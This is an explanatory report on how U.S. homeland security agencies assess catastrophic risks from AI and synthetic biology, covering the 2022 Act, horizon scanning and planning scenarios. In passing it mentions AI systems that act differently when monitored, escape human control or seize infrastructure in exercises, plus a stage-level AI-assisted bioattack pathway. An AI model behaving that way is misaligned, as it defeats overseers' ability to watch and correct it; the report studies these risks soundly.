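# How governments assess catastrophic risks from emerging technologies for homeland security

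## What counts as a catastrophe, and who assesses it

National security and emergency agencies assess catastrophic risks from emerging technologies to decide what to prepare for. Artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens are leading examples. The agencies choose which technologies to study, write scenarios, estimate how likely and how harmful those scenarios are, and try to use the results in plans, exercises and budgets. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is mainly responsible for this work and has been legally required to assess global catastrophic risk since December 2022. The United Kingdom does similar work through its national risk assessment.

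### Three sizes of disaster

The U.S. government's duty to assess these risks comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence authorization law. The Act's definitions are now in section 821 of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, and they differ from one another mainly in scale.

A *catastrophic incident* is a natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage, evacuation or disruption in an area. It may overwhelm state and local governments, or interrupt federal operations badly enough to harm national security. *Global catastrophic risk* is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". *Existential risk* is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".

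Asteroids of different sizes show how a catastrophic incident, a global catastrophic risk and an existential risk differ. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the study that DHS commissioned to meet the Act's demands, estimates that an object about 30 metres across, enough to devastate a city, arrives roughly once a century. A strike on an American city would be a catastrophic incident because the state could not handle it alone, but the rest of the world would carry on. An object about 3,000 metres across arrives perhaps once in ten million years and would cause devastation worldwide, so it poses a global catastrophic risk. It also poses an existential risk, because it might leave no survivors. An object about 300 metres across is harder to classify. It could devastate a country, and whether that would set back civilization at the global scale presumably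 depends on the country.

The statute does not specify how many deaths make a disaster global. A paper submitted to the United Nations disaster office sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets. Read literally, the threshold also covers heart disease, which kills more than 20 million people a year. Willis and colleagues conclude that the concept must focus on new events that could cause civilization to collapse. They include slow events, such as harm that builds up as AI spreads through critical infrastructure.

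The legal meaning of existential risk is also narrower than the one common in philosophy. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work started much of the academic research on the subject, included outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. His definition could cover a future in which people live on but can never again direct, correct or stop the AI systems around them, an extreme form of what specialists call loss of control. The American definition does not cover such a future, but it would surely count as a global catastrophe, and the Act requires an assessment of both kinds of risk.

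The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", and sets a lower bar for them. They include anything that may cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, even if the harm is not global. The Act's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". Willis and colleagues read the last example, which names no technology, as AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things).

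The statute's wording is usefully broad. "Intentional" covers an attacker using a new tool, "accidental" covers a laboratory leak or an AI system that fails in service, and "development" covers harm that occurs before a product leaves the company or laboratory building it. The statute therefore covers much more than the abuse of technologies such as AI, which the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs had cited to explain the need for the law in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), its report on an earlier version of the bill.

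### What the Act requires

The Secretary of Homeland Security must coordinate the assessment together with the Administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that leads federal disaster response. They must work with senior designees from many other bodies, including the White House science office, the FBI, NASA and the departments of State, Defense, Energy, Commerce, and Health and Human Services.

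The Director of National Intelligence is not on the list. The earlier bill included the Director, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and would have given the whole job to an interagency committee set up by the President. Under the final text, DHS and FEMA may bring in any other stakeholder they think appropriate, so intelligence officials can take part, but the Act does not guarantee that they will.

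Section 823 of the U.S. Code made the first report to Congress due by 23 December 2023 and requires another every ten years. Each report must include:

- experts' estimates of the total risk from all threats together over the coming 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately;
- analyses of the most worrying individual threats, again with separate estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible", and with the uncertainties attached;
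- a full list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years, and why, in words and in numbers;
- an explanation of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risk, and how research, resources or new legal powers might help.

The report must also explain the risks in lay terms and propose ways to keep assessing them between editions. The Act separately requires planning and a national exercise for catastrophic incidents, the smallest of the three scales.

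The demand for separate estimates of likelihood and severity matters because a single risk figure can hide important differences. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths and the certainty of a thousand deaths both have an expected toll of a thousand, but they call for very different preparations.

The reporting duty suits new technologies poorly in two ways. First, Congress excused DHS from estimating an individual threat where no credible estimate is feasible, but it made no such exception for the 30-year total, which can hardly be more credible than the estimates that go into it. Second, the statute requires a report only every ten years, with the second due in December 2033. The risk from supervolcanoes will barely change in that time, but few people would want to rely on a ten-year-old assessment of AI.

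### Who does the assessing

The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, which describes the American system as it stood around 2024, found no office in DHS responsible for assessing risk across all of homeland security. An American official told the OECD that most new risks were identified when senior leaders raised a concern, often after an intelligence briefing, and the department took it up. Below senior leadership, several bodies each assess their own part of the risk.

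The **Science and Technology Directorate**, the research arm of DHS, looks for dangers before they do harm. Its programme on emerging risks began with a list that included synthetic pandemics and hostile uses of AI. It also works on detection. *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* (Graham, 2026) reported that new technologies were forcing the directorate's officials to rethink how they detect biological agents.

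FEMA assesses what the worst disasters would do to the United States. Its national risk assessment looks at deaths, economic damage and psychological effects, and is narrower than the global question in the Act. FEMA also publishes an annual report on how well the country is prepared. It is now less certain how much of this work remains central to the agency. *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) reported that FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, had issued a memorandum in late September that in effect redefined "emergency management".

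The **Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency** (CISA), also part of DHS, covers essential systems such as power, water and communications. A team at its National Risk Management Center looks for emerging risks to them. Each of the 16 officially recognised sectors also has a **sector agency** (formally a Sector Risk Management Agency) that knows the industry, such as the Department of Energy for energy. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 set up a two-year cycle in which these agencies assess their sectors and CISA uses the results to build a national plan. The process was not yet fully working when the OECD examined it. CISA has since gone through a year of layoffs, buyouts and restructuring, and by June 2026 it was preparing to hire hundreds of people, according to *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA publishes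 general guidance, but details of weak points at particular plants and networks often stay out of public view even when they are not classified.

**Intelligence agencies** study the intentions and abilities of people who might cause a catastrophe. Nearly all of that work is secret. An exception is the *Global Trends* series from the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the intelligence community. The 2021 edition was the first to discuss existential risk.

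The last body, the **Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center** (HSOAC), did the analysis for the 2024 assessment. HSOAC is a federally funded research centre that RAND, a private non-profit organisation, runs under contract to give DHS independent advice. Its policy is to publish whenever possible. RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024) shows that its two largest customers in the 2023 fiscal year were FEMA, with about $37 million of work, and the Science and Technology Directorate, with $22 million. These two customers then commissioned the catastrophic risk assessment. That does not make the findings suspect, but HSOAC's independence is the freedom to reach conclusions a client may not welcome, which is weaker than having no client.

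The HSOAC team used only unclassified, non-sensitive literature for the 2024 assessment, so any reader can check the sources. However, the assessment excludes the secret evidence that intelligence agencies collect about hostile groups.

### The basic vocabulary of risk

DHS (2010) published a lexicon so that its components would use terms consistently. The lexicon defines risk as the likelihood of an unwanted outcome combined with the harm it would cause. For a deliberate attack, analysts usually split likelihood into *threat* and *vulnerability*. Threat is the chance that someone attempts the attack, which depends on both intent and ability. Vulnerability is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. *Consequence* is the resulting harm, which may be human, economic or psychological, or may be an organisation's inability to do its job.

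Suppose analysts estimate a 10 per cent chance that somebody attacks a certain water plant this year (the threat) and a 30 per cent chance that such an attack would work (the vulnerability). Multiplying the two gives a 3 per cent likelihood of a successful attack, and the consequence is whatever follows from the loss of the plant. Accidents fit the same scheme if threat means the chance that a failure begins and vulnerability means the chance that the safeguards do not stop it. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called this three-part breakdown philosophically suitable, but that does not imply that analysts can estimate the numbers.

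*Likelihood* is a looser term for chance than *probability*. A likelihood can be a phrase, and intelligence agencies commonly use a scale of phrases from "remote" through "even chance" to "almost certain". A probability is a number between zero and one that must follow the rules of arithmetic. For instance, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to one.

Sometimes analysts cannot defend any such number. Under *deep uncertainty*, they cannot agree on or justify the probabilities, or cannot even list the possible outcomes. The roll of a die is uncertain only in the ordinary sense, because its six outcomes and their odds are known. Willis and colleagues place the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe under deep uncertainty. They warn that low confidence in an estimate means the estimate could easily change, not that the event is improbable.

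### Why a flood is easier

Analysts can estimate the risk of a flood from past measurements. Many rivers have decades of them, and the number of times the water has passed a given height is a fair guide to how often it will do so again. Such records let FEMA offer a National Risk Index, where communities can look up their risk from natural disasters. The index still needs work, according to GAO's *Disaster Risk*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit office. Even without modern records of supervolcanoes, geologists have identified 47 of their giant eruptions from deposits in the ground.

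AI has no such record of catastrophe. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of AI risk, and little rigorous modelling to use instead. There is strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence on laboratory accidents or deliberately engineered pathogens.

A past without catastrophes is weak evidence about future risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is constant, at either one in a thousand or one in a hundred. The probability of going 30 years without one is 97 per cent at the lower rate and 74 per cent at the higher, so 30 quiet years would barely help to tell the two rates apart. Yet over the next 30 years, the period the Act specifies, the chance of at least one such pandemic is 3 per cent at the lower rate and 26 per cent at the higher.

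New technologies also change faster than governments study them, which is rarely true of river basins. The official who spoke to the OECD said a pilot project with RAND took three to four years to produce ten papers on emerging risks, and thought this was too slow for a department trying to look five to ten years ahead.

The hardest problem is that people can change their behaviour in response to defences. DHS calls risks of this kind *adaptive*, and those such as tornadoes, which cannot respond, *non-adaptive*. If one government building is protected by barriers, an attacker may pick the unprotected one next door. In its lexicon, DHS calls this threat shifting. Attackers can also wait, spend more or switch methods. Defences still help, because each of these changes may delay the attacker or expose the plot. In some cases, though, they push the attacker towards a plan that is more likely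 to succeed or would do more harm.

Unlike rainfall, an attacker may choose a target precisely because the damage would be great. Likelihood then depends partly on consequence, so the separate estimates that the Act calls for are not independent of each other. AI is also hard to categorise. The 2010 lexicon classes technological hazards as non-adaptive, on the grounds that their characteristics do not change in reaction to protective measures, but an AI system that behaved differently when it detected monitoring would be a technological hazard that adapts.

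## How technologies are selected and their maturity judged

Before anyone can write a scenario or estimate a risk, somebody has to decide which technologies to study and how soon each could do harm. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair, since nobody will score a technology that nobody selected. Governments call the organised search for early signs of technologies or events that may matter later *horizon scanning*, and DHS has done it in one form or another for about two decades. A White House review from the mid-2000s describes an "Emerging Threats" portfolio at the department, which dealt with scientific advances that could give terrorists new means of attack. The Science and Technology Directorate later sponsored a study of emerging technologies through a university research centre, as GCRI's *DHS Emerging Technologies Project* announced. (GCRI is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute,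 a think tank.)

### The first list

With its Emerging Risks and Technologies programme, the directorate set out to make the search systematic. It wanted a "comprehensive, repeatable process" that would find risks before they damaged security, according to the OECD. In 2023 DHS named eight topics for the first round:

- intelligent swarms, meaning groups of drones or robots that work together autonomously;
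- synthetic pandemics, which would start with engineered pathogens;
- additive manufacturing, or the misuse of 3D printing;
- AI as a threat vector, which covers the ways adversaries could use AI;
- AI information integrity, which is mainly about fake content;
- digital personhood, or how life online changes what counts as a person's identity;
- the space domain and critical infrastructure, including satellites;
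- the metaverse, the immersive virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting.

The eight items differ in kind. Additive manufacturing is a technology, but a synthetic pandemic is an outcome that would depend on several technologies and many other factors. Analysts can sensibly ask when 3D printers will be able to make a certain part. It is much less clear what it would mean for synthetic pandemics to be "available", and comparing the two answers is even harder.

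Two of the eight entries concern AI, and both are about its misuse. No entry covers an AI system that fails in service or that people can no longer control, although the 2022 Act covers accidental as well as intentional threats. This gap is understandable because Congress created the department after a terrorist attack, and later work partly filled it.

CISA, the DHS agency for infrastructure security, has its own list, which draws on research from bodies such as NATO and the World Economic Forum. It also has eight entries, but the only clear overlaps are AI and space. The rest include quantum computing, supply chains, and the satellite signals that provide navigation and timing. Pandemics are missing, presumably because CISA's job is to protect infrastructure. Each list suits the office that wrote it, but a risk that no office is responsible for could be missed. The OECD warned that the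 American practice of dividing work by subject can leave such gaps.

DHS also has a plan for the research it wants to fund between 2024 and 2030, described in IoT World Today's *Homeland Security Unveils Emerging Technologies Road Map*. Unlike a list of dangers, the plan covers technologies the department hopes to use, but digital identity appears in both.

### Judging when a technology will be available

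DHS commissioned a series of reports on the topics, *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, from HSOAC, the research centre that RAND runs for the department. Daniel Gerstein, an author of several of the reports, had previously been acting head of the directorate, according to *The Space Domain and Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an interview about one of them on The Steve Gruber Show. He therefore knew what the department could use, but he did not have an outsider's view of it.

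HSOAC's analysts first narrow the topic to a particular use. They studied AI as it affects critical infrastructure, for example, and the metaverse as it affects crimes against children. They then judge how available the technology will be over the next ten years, using five factors that appear in NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), a summary of the AI study:

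- **Science and technology maturity:** how close the technology, and whatever it depends on, is to reliable use outside the laboratory.
- **Use case, demand and market forces:** whether enough people want the technology to pay for its development.
- **Resources:** whether developers and users have the means to build and run it.
- **Policy, legal, ethical and regulatory impediments:** whether rules or public objections will slow it down.
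- **Technology accessibility:** how easily people other than its developers can obtain and use it.

Maturity is the most familiar of the five. Engineers often rate it on a nine-step scale developed by NASA, which runs from an observed basic principle to a system that has worked in real operations. The scale was designed to track a developer's progress towards a working product. It does not measure how many other people could use the product, which may matter more for security. For example, a technique that works in only one laboratory can be fully mature even if a terrorist group could not use it.

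The next step is to divide the ten years into periods. HSOAC's study of drone swarms used the next three years, three to five years, and five to ten years, according to Counter-IED Report's *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*. The periods are useful because they roughly match different decisions. An agency can train staff for a danger two years away, but it may do better to fund research on one eight years away.

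Finally, the analysts describe scenarios in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Availability affects threat most directly, because a cheaper and easier technology lets more people attempt an attack. The analysts have to judge separately whether an attempt would succeed and how much harm would follow.

In *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, Gerstein (2025) expected the technologies underlying the metaverse to become cheaper, more capable and more widely available, with few legal or ethical barriers. Four of the five factors therefore suggested rapid growth, but demand was so unclear that Gerstein called the timelines for the metaverse's expansion speculative. Averaging the five factors would have hidden this uncertainty. When one factor can hold back all the others, it makes more sense to base the technology's estimated timeline on that factor.

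The same study is also evidence that the metaverse was an odd choice. Criminals were already using ordinary online platforms to target children, and the overlap was so great that Gerstein could not determine what share of the crimes involved the metaverse. The harm was real, but the technology was a poor way to define the problem. Senior leaders' concerns drive much of the selection in DHS, and those leaders are likely to notice a heavily promoted technology whether or not it deserves their attention.

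Drones illustrate another difficulty, which is that a technology can become dangerous before its most advanced form is mature. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* on drone swarms judged that they could manage only simpler missions "for now", such as aerial light shows. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, reported that by September 2025 cheap drones had given many more armed forces and groups the means to make precise attacks in large numbers. Both judgements can be true, because a swarm that coordinates itself is difficult to build, but an attacker may not need one if many ordinary drones will do. HSOAC's study covered single drones as well as swarms and treated them as a current threat. An analyst who had taken the phrase "intelligent swarms" literally could have put the danger years too late.

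### An available technology and an uncertain catastrophe

In *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy (2024) assessed the risk that somebody would start a pandemic with an engineered virus. They expected more potential terrorists to have access to synthetic biology over the following ten years, according to extracts in The Sociable's *Advances in biotech increase potential for synthetic pandemics, bioterror attacks* (2024). Their evidence was mostly about how accessible the technology was, which is a separate question from whether its use would be catastrophic. Equipment had become affordable, and high school students were using methods that had been state of the art a decade earlier.

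The authors did not conclude that pandemics would become easy to cause. They made three assumptions about the people involved:

- A terrorist organisation with a state behind it would face few limits.
- Any other attacker would need skill both to engineer a pathogen and to carry out an attack with it.
- Even an attacker who managed both might not cause a pandemic, because nobody can be sure how a new pathogen will evolve once it is spreading.

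The third assumption limits the estimated risk most. Gerstein and colleagues thought skilled attackers could very likely make a pathogen that passes between people, but they were much less sure it would keep spreading. They also thought that, after the initial release, the result might be no worse than a natural pandemic such as COVID-19. So the technology could become steadily more available while the chance of a global catastrophe remained very uncertain.

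The first assumption may get less scrutiny than it deserves in a study of technology. If state support removes most of the obstacles, the number of states willing to give it could matter more than the price of laboratory equipment. Estimating that number is a job for intelligence agencies and can't be done by studying how mature a technology is.

The evidence about students is also weaker than it seems. It shows that individual methods spread quickly, but a student who can perform one method under supervision is still far from able to complete a whole project without help.

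### Tracking which barriers are falling

RAND later developed a method that addresses this gap between single methods and whole projects. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) wanted to measure how far new technologies lower the barriers for nonstate actors, such as terrorists. (Willis also led the 2024 catastrophic risk assessment.) They asked experts to judge the current and near-term maturity of eight disruptive life-science technologies, then used the ratings to assess how each technology affects the stages of creating a biological agent.

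The sequence matters because the hardest stage limits a project's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of two stages and a 5 per cent chance of completing a third. Its chance of completing all three is about 4 per cent. A new technology that made one of the easy stages certain would raise that only to 4.5 per cent, while one that raised the chance at the hard stage to 20 per cent would raise it to about 16 per cent. An impressive technology may therefore matter much less than a dull one that helps with the hardest stage.

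Del Castello and Willis set out to measure changes in the threat, which is easier than measuring the threat itself. Nobody has a defensible figure for the yearly chance of a biological attack by terrorists. But experts may still be able to agree that a particular obstacle is lower than it was two years ago, and that can be enough to justify new safeguards at that point. However, the results cannot be compared with the risk of an earthquake or a nuclear war, because a threat that has doubled may still be very small.

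The study considers both a technology's maturity and its diffusion, meaning whether it has spread beyond the people who developed it. The authors present the study as a demonstration. They think the method can show which technologies deserve the most concern, and recommend using a broader variety of experts in future. Variety matters because a scientist who uses a technique every day may have forgotten how hard it was to learn, and may know little about the other stages. Somebody who has studied failed terrorist projects would probably give different answers.

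An earlier framework from the National Academies was broader than RAND's. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, the Department of Defense requested it in 2016, and it had four factors: how usable a technology is, how usable its products would be as a weapon, what the people involved would need, and how far the authorities could prevent or limit the harm. The Academies then applied the framework to the science of the day and estimated when new vulnerabilities might arise. RAND designed its narrower method to be transparent and repeatable. For technologies that change every year, being able to repeat an assessment with little effort may be more useful than covering everything once.

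### Whether a group would adopt it

A group that could use a new technology may still prefer a gun, so researchers on the Anticipating Terrorist Technology Adoption to Secure the Homeland (ATTASH) project study whether extremists would adopt a technology as well as whether they could. ATTASH is part of the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), which HDIAC's *Emerging Threats and Terrorist Malign Use of Commercial Technologies* (2025) describes as the DHS centre of excellence for counterterrorism research. The University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Anticipating Terrorist Technology Adoption to Secure the Homeland* says the project aims to give several parts of DHS a lasting way to identify worrying technologies, rank them and find chances to intervene.

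The project's horizon scan, *Emerging CBRN Technology*, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technologies. It starts from the view that nobody can understand the threat from the technical side alone. Earnhardt and Ackerman had already explored this idea in *Modelling Terrorist Technology Transfer*, which built a first model of how technologies reach terrorists, a subject they thought researchers had neglected. Ackerman later presented ATTASH in *Predicting What They Use* (2024) at NCITE's annual conference.

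Asking about adoption usually makes a threat look smaller, because many terrorist groups take up new technology fairly late, when it is cheap and well understood. CREST's *Emerging Tech and Terrorism*, by NCITE researchers, warns counterterrorism staff not to overlook the exceptions. Louis Beam, an American white supremacist, and his followers were using computers in 1984, when fewer than one in ten Americans owned one. The typical group is a reasonable guide to ordinary terrorism but a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a single early adopter would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

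Failed attempts are also easy to misread. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* describes a four-stage pattern in how violent groups adopt consumer technology. In the first stage, a group tries a new technology and does badly. In the second, companies improve the technology for their ordinary customers, and the group benefits without doing any of the engineering. An analyst who saw only the first stage might conclude that the technology was useless to terrorists, when the failure showed that somebody wanted to use it and was waiting for a better version.

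This approach fits only deliberate attacks. If DHS ranked technologies by their appeal to terrorists, it would miss laboratory accidents and AI malfunctions in a power grid, which can happen without an enemy adopting the technology.

### The forecast that AI would stay narrow

HSOAC's study of AI in critical infrastructure, published by Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy in April 2024, contains the clearest prediction in the series. It covers both AI that monitors and controls infrastructure and AI that adversaries use against it. Including the first use added accidental failures, which the original list had left out.

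The assessment divides AI into three categories. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) handles specific kinds of task, artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can, and artificial superintelligence exceeds human ability. According to the assessment, as reported by NISO, AI "will very likely still only have achieved ANI" at the end of the ten-year period.

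The forecast runs to 2034 but already looks badly wrong. By late 2026 a single commercial model can complete a day's skilled programming, prove new mathematical theorems and help to design scientific experiments, which makes it hard to call narrow. Other researchers at RAND had changed their language well before then. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on crisis exercises about the arrival of AGI, including one in which an AI system takes control of robots, drones and infrastructure. These exercises were not predictions, but by July 2026 *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) referred to "existing and potentially much more advanced" AGI, as though some form of AGI already existed.

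Gerstein and Leidy's forecast could still prove right in 2034 if AGI means matching skilled people at nearly everything, because today's systems still fall short in a good deal of professional work. They also wrote "very likely", a phrase American intelligence agencies use for a probability of 80 to 95 per cent. If they meant something similar, they left a 5 to 20 per cent chance that AI would go further.

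Neither point helps much. A forecast that still counts as correct after such a large change in what AI can do could not have shown an infrastructure owner what to prepare for. Even a 5 per cent chance is high for catastrophic risk, where agencies plan for events they expect once in a thousand years. It would have justified a separate analysis of what more general AI could do to infrastructure.

The categories seem to be the main problem. They have no place for a system that can attempt almost any task but does some unreliably, which is what AI has turned out to be. They also don't separate a program that answers questions from one that acts on its own for hours, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone running a power grid. Gerstein and Leidy could instead have applied their five factors to specific abilities and asked, for instance, when an AI agent would be able to operate industrial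 software for a day without supervision. Readers could then have checked their forecasts against what happened.

The RAND study relied on research about smart cities, according to its abstract, and gave that research too much weight. AI in smart cities mostly meant separate systems for separate jobs, but the study also had test results that suggested broader abilities. AI had overtaken people at reading and image recognition, and had reached roughly 85 to 98 per cent of human performance in common sense, basic mathematics and writing code, according to prog.world's summary of the study, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. For a ten-year forecast, the speed at which AI had reached those scores was more informative than the scores themselves.

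Slow review made the error last longer. The DHS official who complained to the OECD about ten papers in three to four years was apparently describing this series. At that pace, if HSOAC worked through all ten topics before returning to the first, the three-year period in its original forecast would already be over. Faster review alone would not have been enough, because a reviewer in 2025 who used the same three categories could have ticked "narrow" again.

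### Faster ways to keep watch

*Knowledge Gaps and Future Vulnerabilities Arising from New and Emerging UAS Technology*, a newer study by Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, is a "rapid review" of consumer drones for homeland security. It brings together recent academic and industry literature on what is changing the technology, including AI, new communications networks and hobbyists' inventions. A review like this can only be as current as the literature, but a small team can repeat it often.

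Forecasting questions can be quicker still, because forecasters can revise their answers whenever news arrives. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Biotech capability questions* include one on seed funding, the early investment that new biotechnology companies receive. The reasoning is that more money may let more researchers work with dangerous pathogens. This is a rather weak warning sign, since funding could double because of new cancer drugs without making an attack any easier. Analysts would learn more from a question about the hardest remaining stage of a project, but asking it on a public forecasting site would show an attacker where to concentrate.

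## How catastrophic scenarios are written and chosen

"AI" and "synthetic biology" are too broad for emergency planners to prepare for in general. A scenario describes one specific event, such as an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory, including its cause and effects. Analysts can then estimate how likely the event is and how much harm it would do, planners can work out what they would need, and officials can rehearse their response.

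A scenario written for one of these uses can mislead people who put it to another. Governments and their researchers rely on five main types:

- A **standard planning event** is a disaster that many agencies all prepare for, so that their plans rest on the same assumptions.
- A **reasonable worst case** is severe enough to test plans but still plausible.
- A **storyline** is a step-by-step causal account of how a catastrophe could unfold. It has no overall probability, which is why the 2024 catastrophic risk assessment could use storylines where its authors had no defensible number.
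- An **exercise scenario** gives people a crisis to manage, usually with new information arriving in stages.
- A set of **alternative futures** describes several ways the world might develop, so that a government can look for policies that would work in most of them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) is built around alternative futures for AI. In the "mirage" future, AI is overhyped and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and distracted policymakers. In "normal technology", AI spreads through society much as electricity did, and the harm comes from careless use and from giving more people dangerous abilities. In "autonomous power", AI leads to systems that people may be unable to control. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, also describes a set of futures, as do the British government's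 AI scenarios for 2030.

The three futures are not equally likely. The mirage view, in particular, is much harder to defend in late 2026 than it was two years earlier. Such a set is useful because it exposes assumptions. The Federation suggests asking, for any proposal, what evidence would count against it and whether that evidence would arrive in time to change course.

### The 15 National Planning Scenarios

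The best-known American planning scenarios are the 15 disasters described in the *National Planning Scenarios* (2006), a document for federal, state and local officials. The planners wanted the smallest set of credible events that would cover the full range of tasks responders might face.

*Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition* lists 12 of the 15 scenarios as deliberate attacks, eight of them biological or chemical. The other four are a nuclear attack, a radiological attack, an attack with homemade bombs, and a cyberattack on the financial system. The remaining three scenarios are natural disasters: an influenza pandemic, an earthquake in a major city, and a hurricane on the East Coast.

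Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) includes a table of each scenario's projected consequences. The nuclear device forces at least 450,000 people to evacuate and contaminates 3,000 square miles. The anthrax attack kills or injures 13,000 people, while the influenza pandemic kills 87,000 and puts 300,000 in hospital.

Much else depended on which scenarios were selected. An official graphic, *HSPD-8* (2005), shows the 15 scenarios leading to a list of tasks responders might have to perform, and then to the Target Capabilities List, which set out what agencies at every level of government should be able to do. Anything needed after a terrorist attack could therefore appear in up to 12 scenarios, while something needed only after a hurricane would appear in one.

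The mix was defensible because attacks differ more from one another in the response they require than earthquakes do. A nerve agent and plague, for example, call for different equipment and medicine. Planners who wanted to cover the range of responses would therefore include many attacks even if they thought natural disasters were more common. But readers could easily mistake the list for a picture of the overall risk, with terrorism accounting for 80 per cent of it.

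The scenarios were less suitable for emerging technologies. Twelve were attacks and three were natural events, so none covered an accident such as a laboratory leak or a failure of automated control systems. The planners also based the attacks largely on what terrorists were already suspected of being able to do. That kept the scenarios credible, but it excluded most of what a new technology might enable terrorists to do.

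The figures are also outdated. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, over ten times the toll in the pandemic scenario. A health department that had fully prepared for that scenario could still have been overwhelmed by COVID-19.

### Building a reasonable worst case

In a newer approach, the people who run essential services help write the scenarios. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22, 2024) sets a two-year cycle of infrastructure assessments. Each sector agency consults a council of companies and draws on company data, intelligence and law enforcement information. CISA looks for risks that cross sectors, such as several sectors' dependence on the same technology.

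According to the OECD, agencies and companies in this cycle jointly write reasonable worst cases, which must be both plausible and severely consequential. Making a scenario more severe tends to make it less plausible, so to meet both conditions the group has to specify details such as how many sites fail at once, how long they stay out of action and whether the backups work. Often only the companies know these details. For example, an engineer might point out that a replacement part takes a year to arrive, when a federal analyst would have guessed a month.

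The method assumes that measures designed for the worst case will also help in milder ones. This is often true when the milder event is a smaller version of the worst case. A hospital with enough fuel to run its generators for two weeks can manage a two-day power cut.

The assumption that preparing for a severe event also covers milder ones fails when the milder event is of a different kind. A stockpile of influenza drugs is little use against a coronavirus, however mild the outbreak. The assumption can also fail when the response to the severe event is too harmful to use in a milder one. Disconnecting a region's power network might be justified during a national cyberattack, but it would do far more harm than a minor intrusion, so a government that had prepared only this measure would have no suitable response to the intrusion.

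Slow events are a particular problem in planning for AI risks. A plan for sudden collapse takes effect when something obviously breaks. If an AI system made slightly poor decisions across a supply network for months, officials might never activate the plan, even if the total damage was large. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by keeping each incident too small to trigger a national response.

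One partial remedy is to plan without specifying the cause. A DHS official described three kinds of plan to the OECD: plans for a specific risk, plans for a condition such as a major power cut, whatever its cause, and plans for any major incident. Planning for a condition suits new technologies because nobody has to predict which one will cause the disruption. But the cause still matters for recovery. Engineers should restore power as fast as they can after a storm, but if the cause was an attack by software that is still in the network, restoring everything quickly could allow another attack.

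The assessment cycle has stopped for now. DHS told GAO that a March 2025 executive order had paused NSM-22, and that agencies could not develop sector assessments until a review of the policy was finished, according to a July 2026 update to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The same order moved infrastructure policy from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). It also led to the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which focuses on the most significant threats rather than every possible one, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026).

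This change makes the choice of scenarios more important. A government that prepares for all hazards will have some general readiness even for a danger nobody thought of, but one that concentrates on a few selected risks may be poorly prepared for the rest. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that in 2025 the U.S. government eliminated the legal framework for confidential coordination between agencies and companies. This makes it harder to get the industry's help in choosing scenarios, because few companies will describe their worst weaknesses if outsiders might read about them.

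### Five ways a new technology could cause a catastrophe

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps AI catastrophes as a sequence from a hazard, such as a model with dangerous abilities, through an event to its consequences. Chin calls this risk pathway modelling. The more familiar term, threat modelling, implies an attacker, and some AI catastrophes would not have one.

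Most scenarios about emerging technology fall into five classes. The table shows a simplified pathway for each class and the earliest point at which a government might realistically notice the threat.

| Scenario | Trigger | Main steps | First chance to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack | Somebody who wants to cause mass harm gains access to a capable AI model | The model helps with work the person could not do alone; the person releases a pathogen; the disease spreads | Suspicious use of the model or suspicious purchases; failing that, the first unusual patients |
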